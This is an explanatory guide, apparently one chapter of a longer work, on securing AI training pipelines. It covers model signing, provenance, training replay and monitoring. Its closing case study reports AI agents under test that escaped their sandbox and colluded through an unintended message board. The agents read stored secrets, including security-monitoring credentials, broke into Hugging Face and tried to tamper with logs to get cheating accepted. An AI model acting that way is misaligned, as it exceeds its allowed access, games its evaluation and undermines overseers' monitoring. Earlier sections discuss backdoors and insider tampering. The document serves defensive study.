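The tree also lets a person check one file without having the others. A colleague who has saved only the root receives file 3 along with h4, h12 and h5678. She computes h3 from the file, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals her saved root, file 3 is the one the team originally recorded. Checking one of eight files takes three other hashes, and each doubling of the number of files adds one more. To check one of the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's duplicate removal, 34 hashes, about one kilobyte in total, would be enough.

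### Signatures and append-only logs

A hash does not show who computed it, so an intruder who can replace both a file and its published hash can make the two match. A digital signature addresses this problem with a pair of keys. The signer combines a private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

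Checking a model's signature is reliable only if the user has the signer's real public key. If a download page supplies the model, the signature and the key, an intruder who controls the page can replace all three. Users need to get the key from a separate source, or rely on a certificate in which a trusted organisation states whose key it is. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists the options for signing a model: a bare key, a certificate that the signer issues to itself, a certificate from a recognised authority, or Sigstore.

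Sigstore, a free signing service, lets people sign files without keeping a permanent key that they could lose. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate linking that account to a new, short-lived key. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this greatly reduces the work of managing keys. The user checks which account signed the file. Sigstore also records each signature in Rekor, a public append-only log.

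In the simplest append-only log, each entry contains a hash that depends on everything before it:

e(n) = H(e(n−1) ‖ record n)

If someone edits the 40th of 100 records, the hashes from the 40th to the 100th no longer match. However, whoever runs the log could recompute all of them, so somebody else has to keep a recent hash for comparison. Public logs use hash trees, which let outsiders confirm with a few hashes that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. In the example team, the colleague could save the latest hash every Friday somewhere the engineer cannot reach. These checks can't detect an event that nobody recorded.

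### Following a model from data to release

A provenance record shows where a dataset or model came from and each step that produced it. Ordinary software has standards for such records. The in-toto standard defines a signed statement that attaches a claim to a file's hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what to claim about a build. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* explains that an SLSA record identifies the system that built the file and lists the instructions, parameters, environment variables and dependency hashes.

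For models, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how it works. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest, written as an in-toto statement. It signs the statement and saves the result as a separate file in Sigstore's format, whichever kind of key the signer used. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. *Sentry* (2025) applies the same kind of signed statement to datasets.

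The example team could keep these records:

| Step | What the record contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | Source, exact version, hash of every file, result of checking the publisher's signature | Engineer |
| Purchased data | Seller, delivery date, root of the hash tree | Seller, then engineer |
| Filtering | Root before and after, script version, number of examples removed | Engineer, then colleague |
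| Training | Hashes of the starting model, data and software image; settings; order of the examples; hash of each checkpoint | Training service |
| Testing | Hashes of the checkpoint and the tests, scores | Testing service |
| Compression | Hash of the checkpoint, tool version, all settings, hash of the result | Build service |
| Release | Hash of every released file, including the prompt template; names of the approvers | Colleague |

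The records are most useful when software compares them. The hash of each step's output should match the hash of the next step's input. If the training service saved one checkpoint and the testing service tested another, the release should stop until somebody explains the difference. Each service should hold its own signing key, because an engineer who can sign for the testing service can fake its scores.

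CoSAI advises signing a file as soon as it exists, and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. Signing only the weights leaves the other files unprotected. Arif and colleagues, whose attack changed a configuration file and a script, report that signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent the attack. They add that developers rarely do this, because they treat templates and settings as freely editable.

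An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the datasets, code, software packages and weights that make up a system. The two main formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have AI extensions. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that these formats can list a dataset and its hash but do not cryptographically tie the dataset to the weights trained on it. They also point out that model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, require readers to trust the developer. Their alternative, TAIBOM, signs each component and links it to what it was used to produce. TAIBOM's designers made this comparison themselves, and they compared features without testing any of the formats against an attacker.

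The example team's lock file can show whether the team installed a poisoned package, and an inventory can also show which models the team trained with that package. TAIBOM is also intended to detect data poisoning, but it can detect only changes made after someone signed the dataset.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, and its *Granite trust, safety and security* gives users the commands for checking the signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the OMS format to a wider audience in June 2025. Google and its model-sharing site Kaggle have built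 a prototype that signs models automatically when their makers upload them, according to OpenSSF.

Far fewer organisations seem to check signatures than to sign models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) concludes that publishers have adopted signing in practice, but that operators who download and run models still have to set up the checks by hand. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face, so the overall signing rate is unknown.

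Signed code offers a rough comparison, since training code passes through the same tools. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits, or saved changes, in public repositories and found signatures on 17.59%. Only 0.02% of those signatures were from the family that includes Sigstore. The 17.59% figure probably overstates how many programmers sign their work, because GitHub automatically signs changes made on its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) excluded these and changes made by bots, and found correct signatures on 9.65% of about 400,000 commits.

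When a publisher signs a model also matters. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature covers the model's transfer from the catalogue to the user but nothing that happened during training. OpenSSF notes that on sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, nothing indicates that an uploaded model matches what its makers meant to train. Signing on upload would not change that, and someone who had stolen the maker's account could upload a poisoned model and have it signed too.

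### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to a particular key or account signed exactly these files, but not that the training data was clean. If 250 poisoned documents got past the filters, the developer will sign the resulting model without knowing about them.

A signature also doesn't show that the signer was honest. An insider who plants a backdoor can sign the model afterwards, and a signed record of test scores is still only the signer's claim about them. CoSAI accepts this and recommends that users decide which signers to trust and stop trusting any who make a false claim. This helps after a deception is discovered, but a well-made backdoor may never be found. CoSAI goes too far when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signature on a poisoned model could equally be evidence against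 the company that released it.

The signer may also be someone other than the person named on the certificate. In October, for example, an attacker made LiteLLM's own pipeline sign the malicious version. A provenance record that included the source repository's name might have exposed the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI", but only if the attacker could not edit the record and somebody compared the names.

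If someone steals a long-lived signing key, users have to work out which signatures came before the theft. A public log shows when each signature was entered, so users can keep trusting those entered before the theft. The key's owner can also search the log for signatures that nobody in the company made.

Users can also undermine the check if they don't verify who signed the model. IBM tells them to confirm that the signature came from a particular IBM address, because anyone with an account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature under their own name. Checking software should also reject files that are missing from the manifest, because an added script could run even if every listed file is intact. A signature on an old version stays valid after the developer finds a fault in that version, so an attacker who controls a download site could offer it again. The release record therefore needs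 a version number, and users need another way to learn which version is current.

### The compressed file that people run

Many people who run a model on their own computers use a compressed copy, often made by someone other than the model's developer. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. The person who made the copy can sign it, but a dishonest person could also sign a backdoored copy.

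A stronger check is to repeat the compression and compare hashes. Software can be checked in a similar way, and independent machines can already rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tried to apply the idea to the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two had no usable weight file. None of the other 198 recorded all the required information, because the format has no field for the computer and compiler settings used. For 148 of them, the missing settings were the only obstacle, since the original weights and calibration data were available.

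Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. They reproduced one using only the information on the model cards. When they added the compression type of each block of weights and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor. The setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Rounding twice made the results agree on both kinds of processor for the compression types they tested in detail. It changed one model's perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

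Many compressed files also depend on an importance matrix, which measures how much each weight matters on a sample of text. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text and model, and none of its 186 sets of values matched the original exactly. Using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Whoever compresses a model therefore has to publish the matrix itself along with its hash.

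Allowing small differences would be easier than requiring identical bytes, but less safe. In these tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding, and a targeted change to the weights that represent tokens escaped the statistical check. Exact matching can also miss an attack, because someone can design original weights that become harmful only when compressed, even without tampering during compression. The example team should make its own compressed file, test that file, and sign it together with the settings.

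### Comparing the running model with the approved one

A model's weights do not change while it serves customers, so their hash should stay the same. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically comparing the hashes of served models with reference hashes, preferably through hardware that an intruder on the server cannot control. Otherwise the intruder could load different weights and make the server keep reporting the approved hash.

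A simpler option is to have a separate account read the files from storage and hash them. This catches a swapped file, but misses weights altered in the server's memory or loaded from elsewhere. Some serving programs also rearrange or compress weights as they load them, so the bytes in memory differ from those on disk. The developer then needs a second reference hash for the converted form.

CoSAI advises checking a model just before loading it, because the file can change between download and use. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second, hashing the larger Olmo 3 model (64 gigabytes) takes about a minute, and hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes ordinary processors as too slow to check models of that size at every stage, and proposes hashing on graphics processors instead.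 The hashing delay matters little if a company restarts its servers once a week, but more if it starts new ones whenever demand rises.

### Why a model in training has no reference hash

A model in training changes at every step, so nobody has an approved hash to compare it with. The developer can hash a checkpoint as soon as the training program saves it. The program can then check the hash before it resumes from that checkpoint, to detect whether someone replaced the file in storage. But the hash identifies only what the program saved, so if someone had already altered the training code, the corrupted checkpoint would still match its hash.

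Finding out what the weights should have been requires repeating the calculation, which may not give the same bytes. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the results can differ even on the same hardware.

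Storage is another difficulty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a full history might include the weights, gradients, settings and data at each step, but expect this to take too much space. For Olmo 3's roughly 700,000 steps, the weights alone would fill about 45 petabytes. Their hashes would fill only about 22 megabytes, so a developer can record every hash while keeping far fewer checkpoints.

### Replaying parts of a run

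An auditor can repeat short segments of a training run instead of the whole run. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme for this called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves intermediate checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. For each chosen segment, the auditor starts from the saved checkpoint, trains on the listed data and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as honest training.

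Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a forger could forge a proof of training with much less computation. The forger takes the finished weights and invents earlier checkpoints. An optimisation program then adjusts a data point until a training step on it appears to lead from one invented checkpoint to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) criticised the method further. One sensible defence is to publish the hash of the dataset before training starts, so that a forger cannot adjust the data afterwards.

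The number of segments to check depends on how many the forger faked. If a share f of the segments is forged and the auditor picks k at random, the chance of picking at least one forged segment is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of segments forged | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 10% | about 3,000 |

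Dividing Olmo 3's main run into segments of 50 steps would produce about 14,000 segments. Replaying 100 of them would repeat 0.7% of the run and take the original machines nearly eight hours. Replaying 3,000 would repeat about 21% and take more than nine days. An attacker who needed to alter only one segment would escape 100 random checks more than 99% of the time.

Linking the segments makes a single alteration harder to hide. The weights at the end of each segment should have the same hash as those at the start of the next, and the last hash should match the released model's. If an intruder swaps one checkpoint, the hashes no longer match, and anyone can see this without repeating any training. To hide the swap, the intruder would have to falsify a segment's record, which replaying that segment would expose.

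Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a newer version of this approach. The trainer first posts a fixed plan with the dataset and settings. At the end of each pass through the data, the trainer publishes the root of a hash tree over that pass's checkpoints. The auditor then replays ten random segments of 50 steps and measures the error in each:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the trainer's recorded result and ŵ is the auditor's result. An error of zero means the two results agree exactly, and an error of one means they differ by as much as the weights moved during the segment. The auditor sets the tolerance by replaying segments of their own training run.

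SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the gradients (the slopes that set each weight update) or used wrongly labelled data. It accepted some runs in which the trainer had skipped part of the training and invented the record for that part. When 10% of a run was invented, 31% to 47% of runs passed, depending on the type of model. The formula predicts about 35% for ten checks. No runs passed when half was invented.

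A second layer of SciCheck compares statistics from each training step with those from the auditor's own run. One statistic measures how closely the gradients agree in direction. Flipping the sign of a share s of the gradients multiplies it by about (1 − 2s)², so flipping 10% reduces it to about 64% of its value in an honest run. Invented runs passed this layer because the trainer had copied genuine statistics. Replay alone did about as well as both layers together.

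These tests used models with at most 500,000 weights, and the larger Olmo 3 model has 64,000 times as many. Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, mostly because the auditor trains a reference model. The auditor had a 1.5% to 12% chance of picking any single altered segment. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgeries designed to pass replay, such as the one Zhang and colleagues demonstrated.

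The tolerance for rounding differences can also let tampering pass. Those differences pushed the tolerance as high as 0.84 in some runs of the image classifier. One dishonest trainer passed because 35 of the 50 steps in the auditor's only suspicious segment were genuine, which lowered the segment's error to 0.58, under the limit of 0.65. A few documents secretly added to a large language model's training data would change a segment far less than this trainer did.

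### Training that repeats exactly

If training repeats bit for bit, the auditor can compare hashes and needs no tolerance. According to PyTorch's documentation, as summarised in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), fixed random seeds and the right settings can make training repeatable on one kind of machine with one version of the software, but the same result is not guaranteed on a different graphics processor or a later version. *OVIG* (2026) adds that exact repetition is hard to achieve in systems tuned for speed.

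Recent work has made exact repetition look more practical. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system for companies that pay others to fine-tune their models. Its developers ran short fine-tunes on models with about 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, then replayed all 2,100 steps and got identical results every time. The fixed order of calculation made each step about 9% to 13% slower and hardly affected accuracy. The runs were only 300 steps long, so they provide little evidence about pre-training that lasts for months.

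*OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, goes further by fixing the order of calculation across a group of machines. Its developers report that anyone can replay any single step on one ordinary machine, even if its hardware differs from the original. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional replay with quick tests of the model's behaviour during training, and report that this adds little work for the trainer on models with 100 million to two billion weights.

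Exact replay would reveal small additions. Suppose an insider slipped 250 unrecorded documents into Olmo 3's main run, each in a different segment. About 1.8% of the segments would fail an exact comparison, and checking 100 segments at random would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor must choose the segments after the trainer has committed to the whole record, because a trainer who knows the choice in advance can tamper only with other segments.

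Even an exact replay confirms only that the trainer used the recorded data in the recorded way. If the 250 poisoned documents were already in the dataset when the developer hashed it, every replay will reproduce their effect and every hash will match. SciCheck caught wrongly labelled data because the auditor had the correct labels. If the auditor's copy contains the poison too, the developer has to rely on the data filters and on tests of the finished model to find it.

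### Proofs and trusted hardware

Replay requires the auditor to see the data and weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses such proofs for LoRA fine-tuning. It proves that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, a declared training method and a dataset whose hash the trainer had published.

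The researchers measured 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove each training step of 2,048 tokens, and less than a fifth of a second to check the final proof. If the example team's 50,000 examples averaged 512 tokens each, one pass would take 12,500 steps, and proving them one after another would take 58 to 108 hours. The system also replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3%. Other groups would have to repeat these results before a company relied on them. *OVIG* describes current proof systems as too costly and difficult to use for routine training of large models.

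Trusted hardware is much faster. The processor runs a program in a protected area, measures its code and signs a statement about it with a key built into the chip. A customer can use the statement to check that a rented machine ran the approved training program. Akgül and colleagues object that trusted hardware alone cannot establish which data the trainer used. They are right if the statement covers only the code, but the program could also hash its data and include the hash in the statement. The hardware does not check whether the approved program is safe, so it will sign a valid statement even if the program contains a poisoned package.

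The protection also depends on the hardware's design. *OVIG* warns of side channels, such as timing or memory use, that leak information from the protected area, and of attacks by whoever controls the surrounding machine. If a team rents its machines, that may be the rental company's staff. A leak threatens integrity if it exposes the signing key, because the thief could then sign statements about training that never took place.

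The example team may not need either technology. With 32 examples in each batch, one pass through its data takes about 1,560 steps, or 32 segments of 50. If somebody had altered one segment, replaying ten would give only a 31% chance of including it. The team could instead make training repeatable from the start and repeat the whole run at a second rental company, with the same processor type and software image. That roughly doubles the training bill. If the final hashes match, anyone who altered the model from the machines must have interfered in the same way at both companies.

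## Monitoring the pipeline and raising alerts

Monitoring a pipeline means recording what happens in it, looking for events that don't fit what its approvals, hashes and signatures set out, and telling someone who can act on them. Any of these steps can fail. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged strange activity by the company's AI agents two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the staff on call let them continue.

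### What to record at each stage

A useful log entry gives the time, the account, the machine, the action and the item affected. If the action needed approval, the entry should also include the approval's reference number, so that software can list every change that has none. Most warning signs also have innocent causes:

| What to record | What would look suspicious | A possible innocent cause |
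|---|---|---|
| Hash and number of items before and after each data step | A dataset changes and no approval matches the change | Someone reran a script with a newer version |
| Filter rules and thresholds, and the share of items rejected | Someone edits a filter without approval, or a canary sample gets through | A new source has a different file format |
| Logins, and each use of a password or key | An account reads stored passwords for the first time | An engineer has changed jobs |
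| Each job's owner, software image and inputs | A job is running that the scheduler did not start | An engineer is testing something by hand |
| Network addresses contacted and amounts sent | A training machine contacts an unlisted address | A package is checking for updates |
| Training loss and restarts | Loss jumps, or a run restarts without a request | A processor is faulty |
| Checkpoint hashes at saving and loading | The two hashes differ | The file did not finish copying |
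| Number of log entries from each machine | A machine goes silent while its job continues | The disk is full |

Logs should record which accounts read files as well as which accounts change them. The spies in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario alter nothing inside the company, so the clearest trace would be several engineers' accounts opening filter code that those engineers had no current reason to read.

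File dates are weak evidence of whether a file has been changed, because someone who can edit a file can often reset its date. Tian Keyu's former colleagues say he did this. Regularly hashing the installed software from a separate account would reveal such an edit even if the date had been reset.

Logs need protection because an intruder who can delete them, as LiteLLM's October attacker did, can hide their other actions. Each machine should send its entries within seconds to an append-only log under a separate account. It should also send a short "still running" entry every minute, so that a missing entry can raise an alert. Without these entries, a machine whose logging has been disabled looks the same as one with nothing to report.

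Developers also need to keep logs long enough to investigate tampering that they discover late. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the company discovers the backdoor nine months after customers start using the model, so logs kept for 90 days would no longer cover the theft of the filters. A million entries a day at 500 bytes each would take up about 180 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Entries can accidentally include passwords or personal messages, so the logging program should remove these before sending the entries.

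### Fixed rules, unusual patterns and AI review

A fixed rule describes an event that should not happen, such as a checkpoint loading with the wrong hash. Rules work quickly, and the person who receives the alert can see why it fired. But they miss any attack that no rule covers. They also weaken over time if staff add an exception after every false alarm.

After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the security-software company Elastic matched its existing rules to the stages of the attack and said that they already covered those types of behaviour. Elastic sells these rules and matched them once the facts were public, so the comparison does not show whether a customer would have caught the attack in time.

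Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for each account, machine or training run and flags departures from it. This can catch attacks that nobody predicted, but it also flags new employees, new projects and unusually busy weeks. If an intruder was already active while the software was learning its baseline, it will treat their activity as normal. A patient intruder can also avoid being flagged by changing their behaviour slowly.

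Those limits are hard to set. Suppose a rule flags any step whose training loss (the logarithm of perplexity) is more than three standard deviations above the recent average. If the variation followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of steps would exceed that limit by chance. Over the 700,000 steps of Olmo 3's main run, this would produce about 945 false alerts, or 21 a day. A higher limit would produce fewer false alerts but would also miss smaller disturbances.

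AI models can review logs by reading related entries together and judging whether they make sense. For example, a model might notice that an engineer approved only to fix a spelling mistake also changed a filter threshold. No single rule would cover every such mismatch. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and that several signals taken together exposed the intrusion.

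In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model checks an AI agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to bypass security. This only helps against AI insiders that write out their reasoning, and the reasoning may leave out important information.

An AI reviewer can also be misled by text in the material it reads. For example, someone could falsely write in a code comment that the security team has approved an edit. The reviewer should look up the approval in the signed records and ignore any claim of approval in the text. The reviewer's user account should not have permission to change the pipeline or close a severe alert.

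Safety filters can also make commercial models unavailable for investigating an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attacker's log with commercial models, the filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. By its own estimate, it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords in the log from reaching an outside provider.

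### Poison that arrives through an approved route

None of these methods reliably detects poisoned data that arrives in the normal way. Suppose the example team's seller delivers 50,000 examples on the agreed date, and ten of them teach the model to write insecure code. The seller's signature is valid, the colleague approves the hash, and the training service uses the approved file. Every log entry is accurate and expected, so neither a rule nor an anomaly detector has anything to flag.

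Training loss is unlikely to reveal a poisoned document. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random token might have a loss of about 11.5, compared with perhaps 2 for a token of ordinary text. A 1,700-token document made entirely of random tokens would raise the average loss of an eight-million-token batch by only about 0.002, which is probably too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A well-written example of insecure code would raise it by even less.

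Monitoring the finished model's output may not reveal the poisoning. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the attackers keep the number of planted bugs within the normal range for AI-written software.

An AI reviewer could read the data itself, and Anthropic has tried something close to this. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a plan to check a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards. The aim was to find serious conflicts that Claude could detect between this material and Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude models should behave. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that the process had found nothing its existing reviews missed, and that it no longer ran the process routinely. A later check of another sample also found nothing.

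Those results could mean that the data was clean or that the reviewer could not detect the problem. Planted test items would help distinguish the two, but Anthropic does not say whether it used any. A sample is also likely to miss small amounts of poison. The exercise was an alignment check, so treating it as a failed search for poison would be wrong.

Monitoring can still catch preparations for such an attack, for example when someone reads the filters, adds a supplier or raises the weight of one source. The developer has to rely on checks of the data and tests of the trained model to find the poison itself before release.

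### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Take an invented developer whose systems record one million events a day, of which one in 100 days is malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

R = d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and b is the share of events that are malicious. Here b is one in 100 million. The detector raises about 1,000 false alerts a day, or 100,000 for each malicious event, so only about one alert in 111,000 is real. At five minutes each, checking a day's alerts would take 83 hours.

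The developer could instead wait for two signals of the same quality before alerting anyone. If the signals' mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag the same event 0.1% × 0.1% of the time, or once in a million events, which leaves about one false alert a day. The detection rate falls to 90% × 90%, or 81%, and about one alert in 124 is real.

Real signals are seldom independent, because one cause often sets off several of them. For example, an engineer travelling to a conference may log in from a new country and at an unusual hour. If the second signal also fires on 10% of the first signal's false alarms, the developer gets 100 false alerts a day instead of the one it would get if the signals were independent. The detection rate for the pair can be anywhere between 80% and 90%, depending on how often both signals miss the same attack, as they would if an intruder used the engineer's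 own laptop during office hours.

It makes sense to pair signals that have different innocent causes. For example, travel can explain a strange login but not a checkpoint with the wrong hash. Some signals are strong enough to act on alone, such as a hash mismatch on an approved dataset.

Decoys are another strong signal of intrusion. A developer can leave a decoy password, which no program or employee has any reason to use, in a storage folder and raise an alert if anyone tries it. If there is one intrusion every 100 days, 30% of intruders try the password, and the decoy causes one false alarm a year, about half of its alerts would be real. It would miss the other 70% of intruders, so it can only supplement other monitoring.

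Grouping alerts by account also helps, because most intruders have to take more than one malicious step. Suppose the million daily events come equally from 1,000 accounts, so that the original detector wrongly flags an average of one event per account per day. If false alarms occurred at random, fewer than one account a day would reach six alerts. An intruder who took ten malicious steps in a day would reach six alerts more than 99% of the time. However, a broken script can produce hundreds of false alerts from one account, and an insider who makes one harmful edit will produce at most one alert.

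An AI reviewer can screen alerts before staff see them. If it dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the real ones, staff would see ten alerts a day instead of 1,000, and overall detection would fall from 90% to about 86%. The developer should measure both rates on planted events and have a person read a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

### Who hears about an alert and who can stop a run

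An alert is only useful if it reaches someone who has the time and authority to act. Three levels of severity are enough for most developers:

| Level | Examples | Who hears and how soon | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One failed login; a small jump in loss | The engineer on duty, in a daily list | Work continues |
| Medium | A filter edit without approval; an unlisted network address | The person on call, within 30 minutes | The team holds the affected data or checkpoint back from release |
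| High | Logs stop during a run; a checkpoint has the wrong hash; somebody uses a decoy | Two people from different teams, within five minutes at any hour | The run pauses unless they can explain the event within 30 minutes |

Several medium alerts about the same account or machine within a month should count as high. Otherwise, a different person may deal with each one, find a reasonable explanation and never learn about the others.

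Anyone on call should be able to pause a run without asking a manager. Restarting it should require two people, at least one from outside the team that owns the run, because restarting too early can do more damage than waiting. A pause should save the current checkpoint and the machine's memory and logs. Deleting the job instead may destroy this evidence.

Pausing a training run often costs less than engineers expect. At an assumed price of $2 per processor per hour, pausing Olmo 3's 1,024 processors for two hours would waste about $4,100, while repeating a week of training would cost about $344,000. At those prices, a pause is worth the money if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the alert is real and that pausing would save the team from repeating the week. The two-signal alerts in the earlier example were real only 0.8% of the time, so a person should check such an alert before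 pausing the run. A hash mismatch on a checkpoint is much stronger evidence. The calculation leaves out the harm from releasing a tampered model, which would justify pausing at lower odds.

People can also use the pause button for sabotage. Tian admits to stopping another intern's jobs, and an attacker could set off false alarms to delay a run or exhaust the people on call. The system should therefore record who paused each run and why. If one account causes repeated pauses, someone outside the team should investigate.

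Sometimes the person who receives an alert is the person who caused it. The alerting system should check who owns the account involved and remove that person from the list of recipients. Each high-severity alert should go to two people who do not report to each other, and neither should be able to close it alone. For an alert about the head of security or the chief executive, the second recipient could be a board member or an outside lawyer. The team should write down these names in advance, since junior staff may not want to choose someone to investigate their own boss.

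An intruder may have stolen a suspicious account from its owner. A responder should phone the owner on a known number, because the intruder may be reading the owner's email and chat. If the evidence suggests the owner is responsible, responders should first secure the logs and limit the account's access. They should also avoid discussing the case in the usual project meetings, which the suspect may attend, as Tian allegedly did.

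Responders should keep a dated record of what they believed at each point and add corrections without overwriting earlier entries, so that a new shift can see how the team's understanding changed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar argument about public statements. OpenAI revised its account of the July incident, and Dubach says that dated corrections preserve what an organisation knew and what changed.

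### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research systems. The agents were trying to find answers to their test, and no one had told them to attack either company. The case is useful for studying monitoring because OpenAI had several warnings and later published when each one arrived.

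The earliest signs came from an internal software store that many test machines shared. Agents working on separate tasks began leaving messages for one another there, which OpenAI had not intended. A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August dates the first such message to 12 May. The main chances to intervene came later:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who later handled the July response |
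| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning | Responders traced it to a test and the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After the software store failed, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised | They took the store offline, rebuilt it and let tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

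The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, 14 days after the June alert. OpenAI's next security alert came more than eight days later, on 19 July. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself and had disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the missed warnings, and OpenAI largely accepts this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The responders on 27 June already knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of its existence and its significance when the store failed seven days later. Each group dealt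 with its own immediate problem, and nobody connected those problems.

The setting also made the June alert easy to dismiss. OpenAI was testing whether models could hack, so hacking activity was normal there. An anomaly detector trained on that environment might have learned to ignore it. A fixed rule about where test machines could connect would have depended less on context.

Chain-of-thought monitoring could have provided another signal, but OpenAI had focused it on coding agents used inside the company and many of its largest training runs, and did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves caution because OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. The claim also covers only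 when staff would have been paged, not whether they would have stopped the test. Staff received the June alert two weeks before the breach and left the test running.

OpenAI's later review also found signs in the training records. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some earned rewards for it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. This suggests that other developers should watch long attempts at apparently impossible tasks more closely, and check any sudden success on them before using the reward in training.

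On 19 July, more than two and a half hours after the alert and while responders were still investigating, agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI. These included credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to switch the sensors off. Even so, monitoring credentials should be in a separate store that the monitored machines cannot reach.

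METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Three people carried out the work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Agents also tried to tamper with logs to make the test's scoring system accept cheating. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, so the explanation of why staff missed the May and June warnings still depends on OpenAI's own account.

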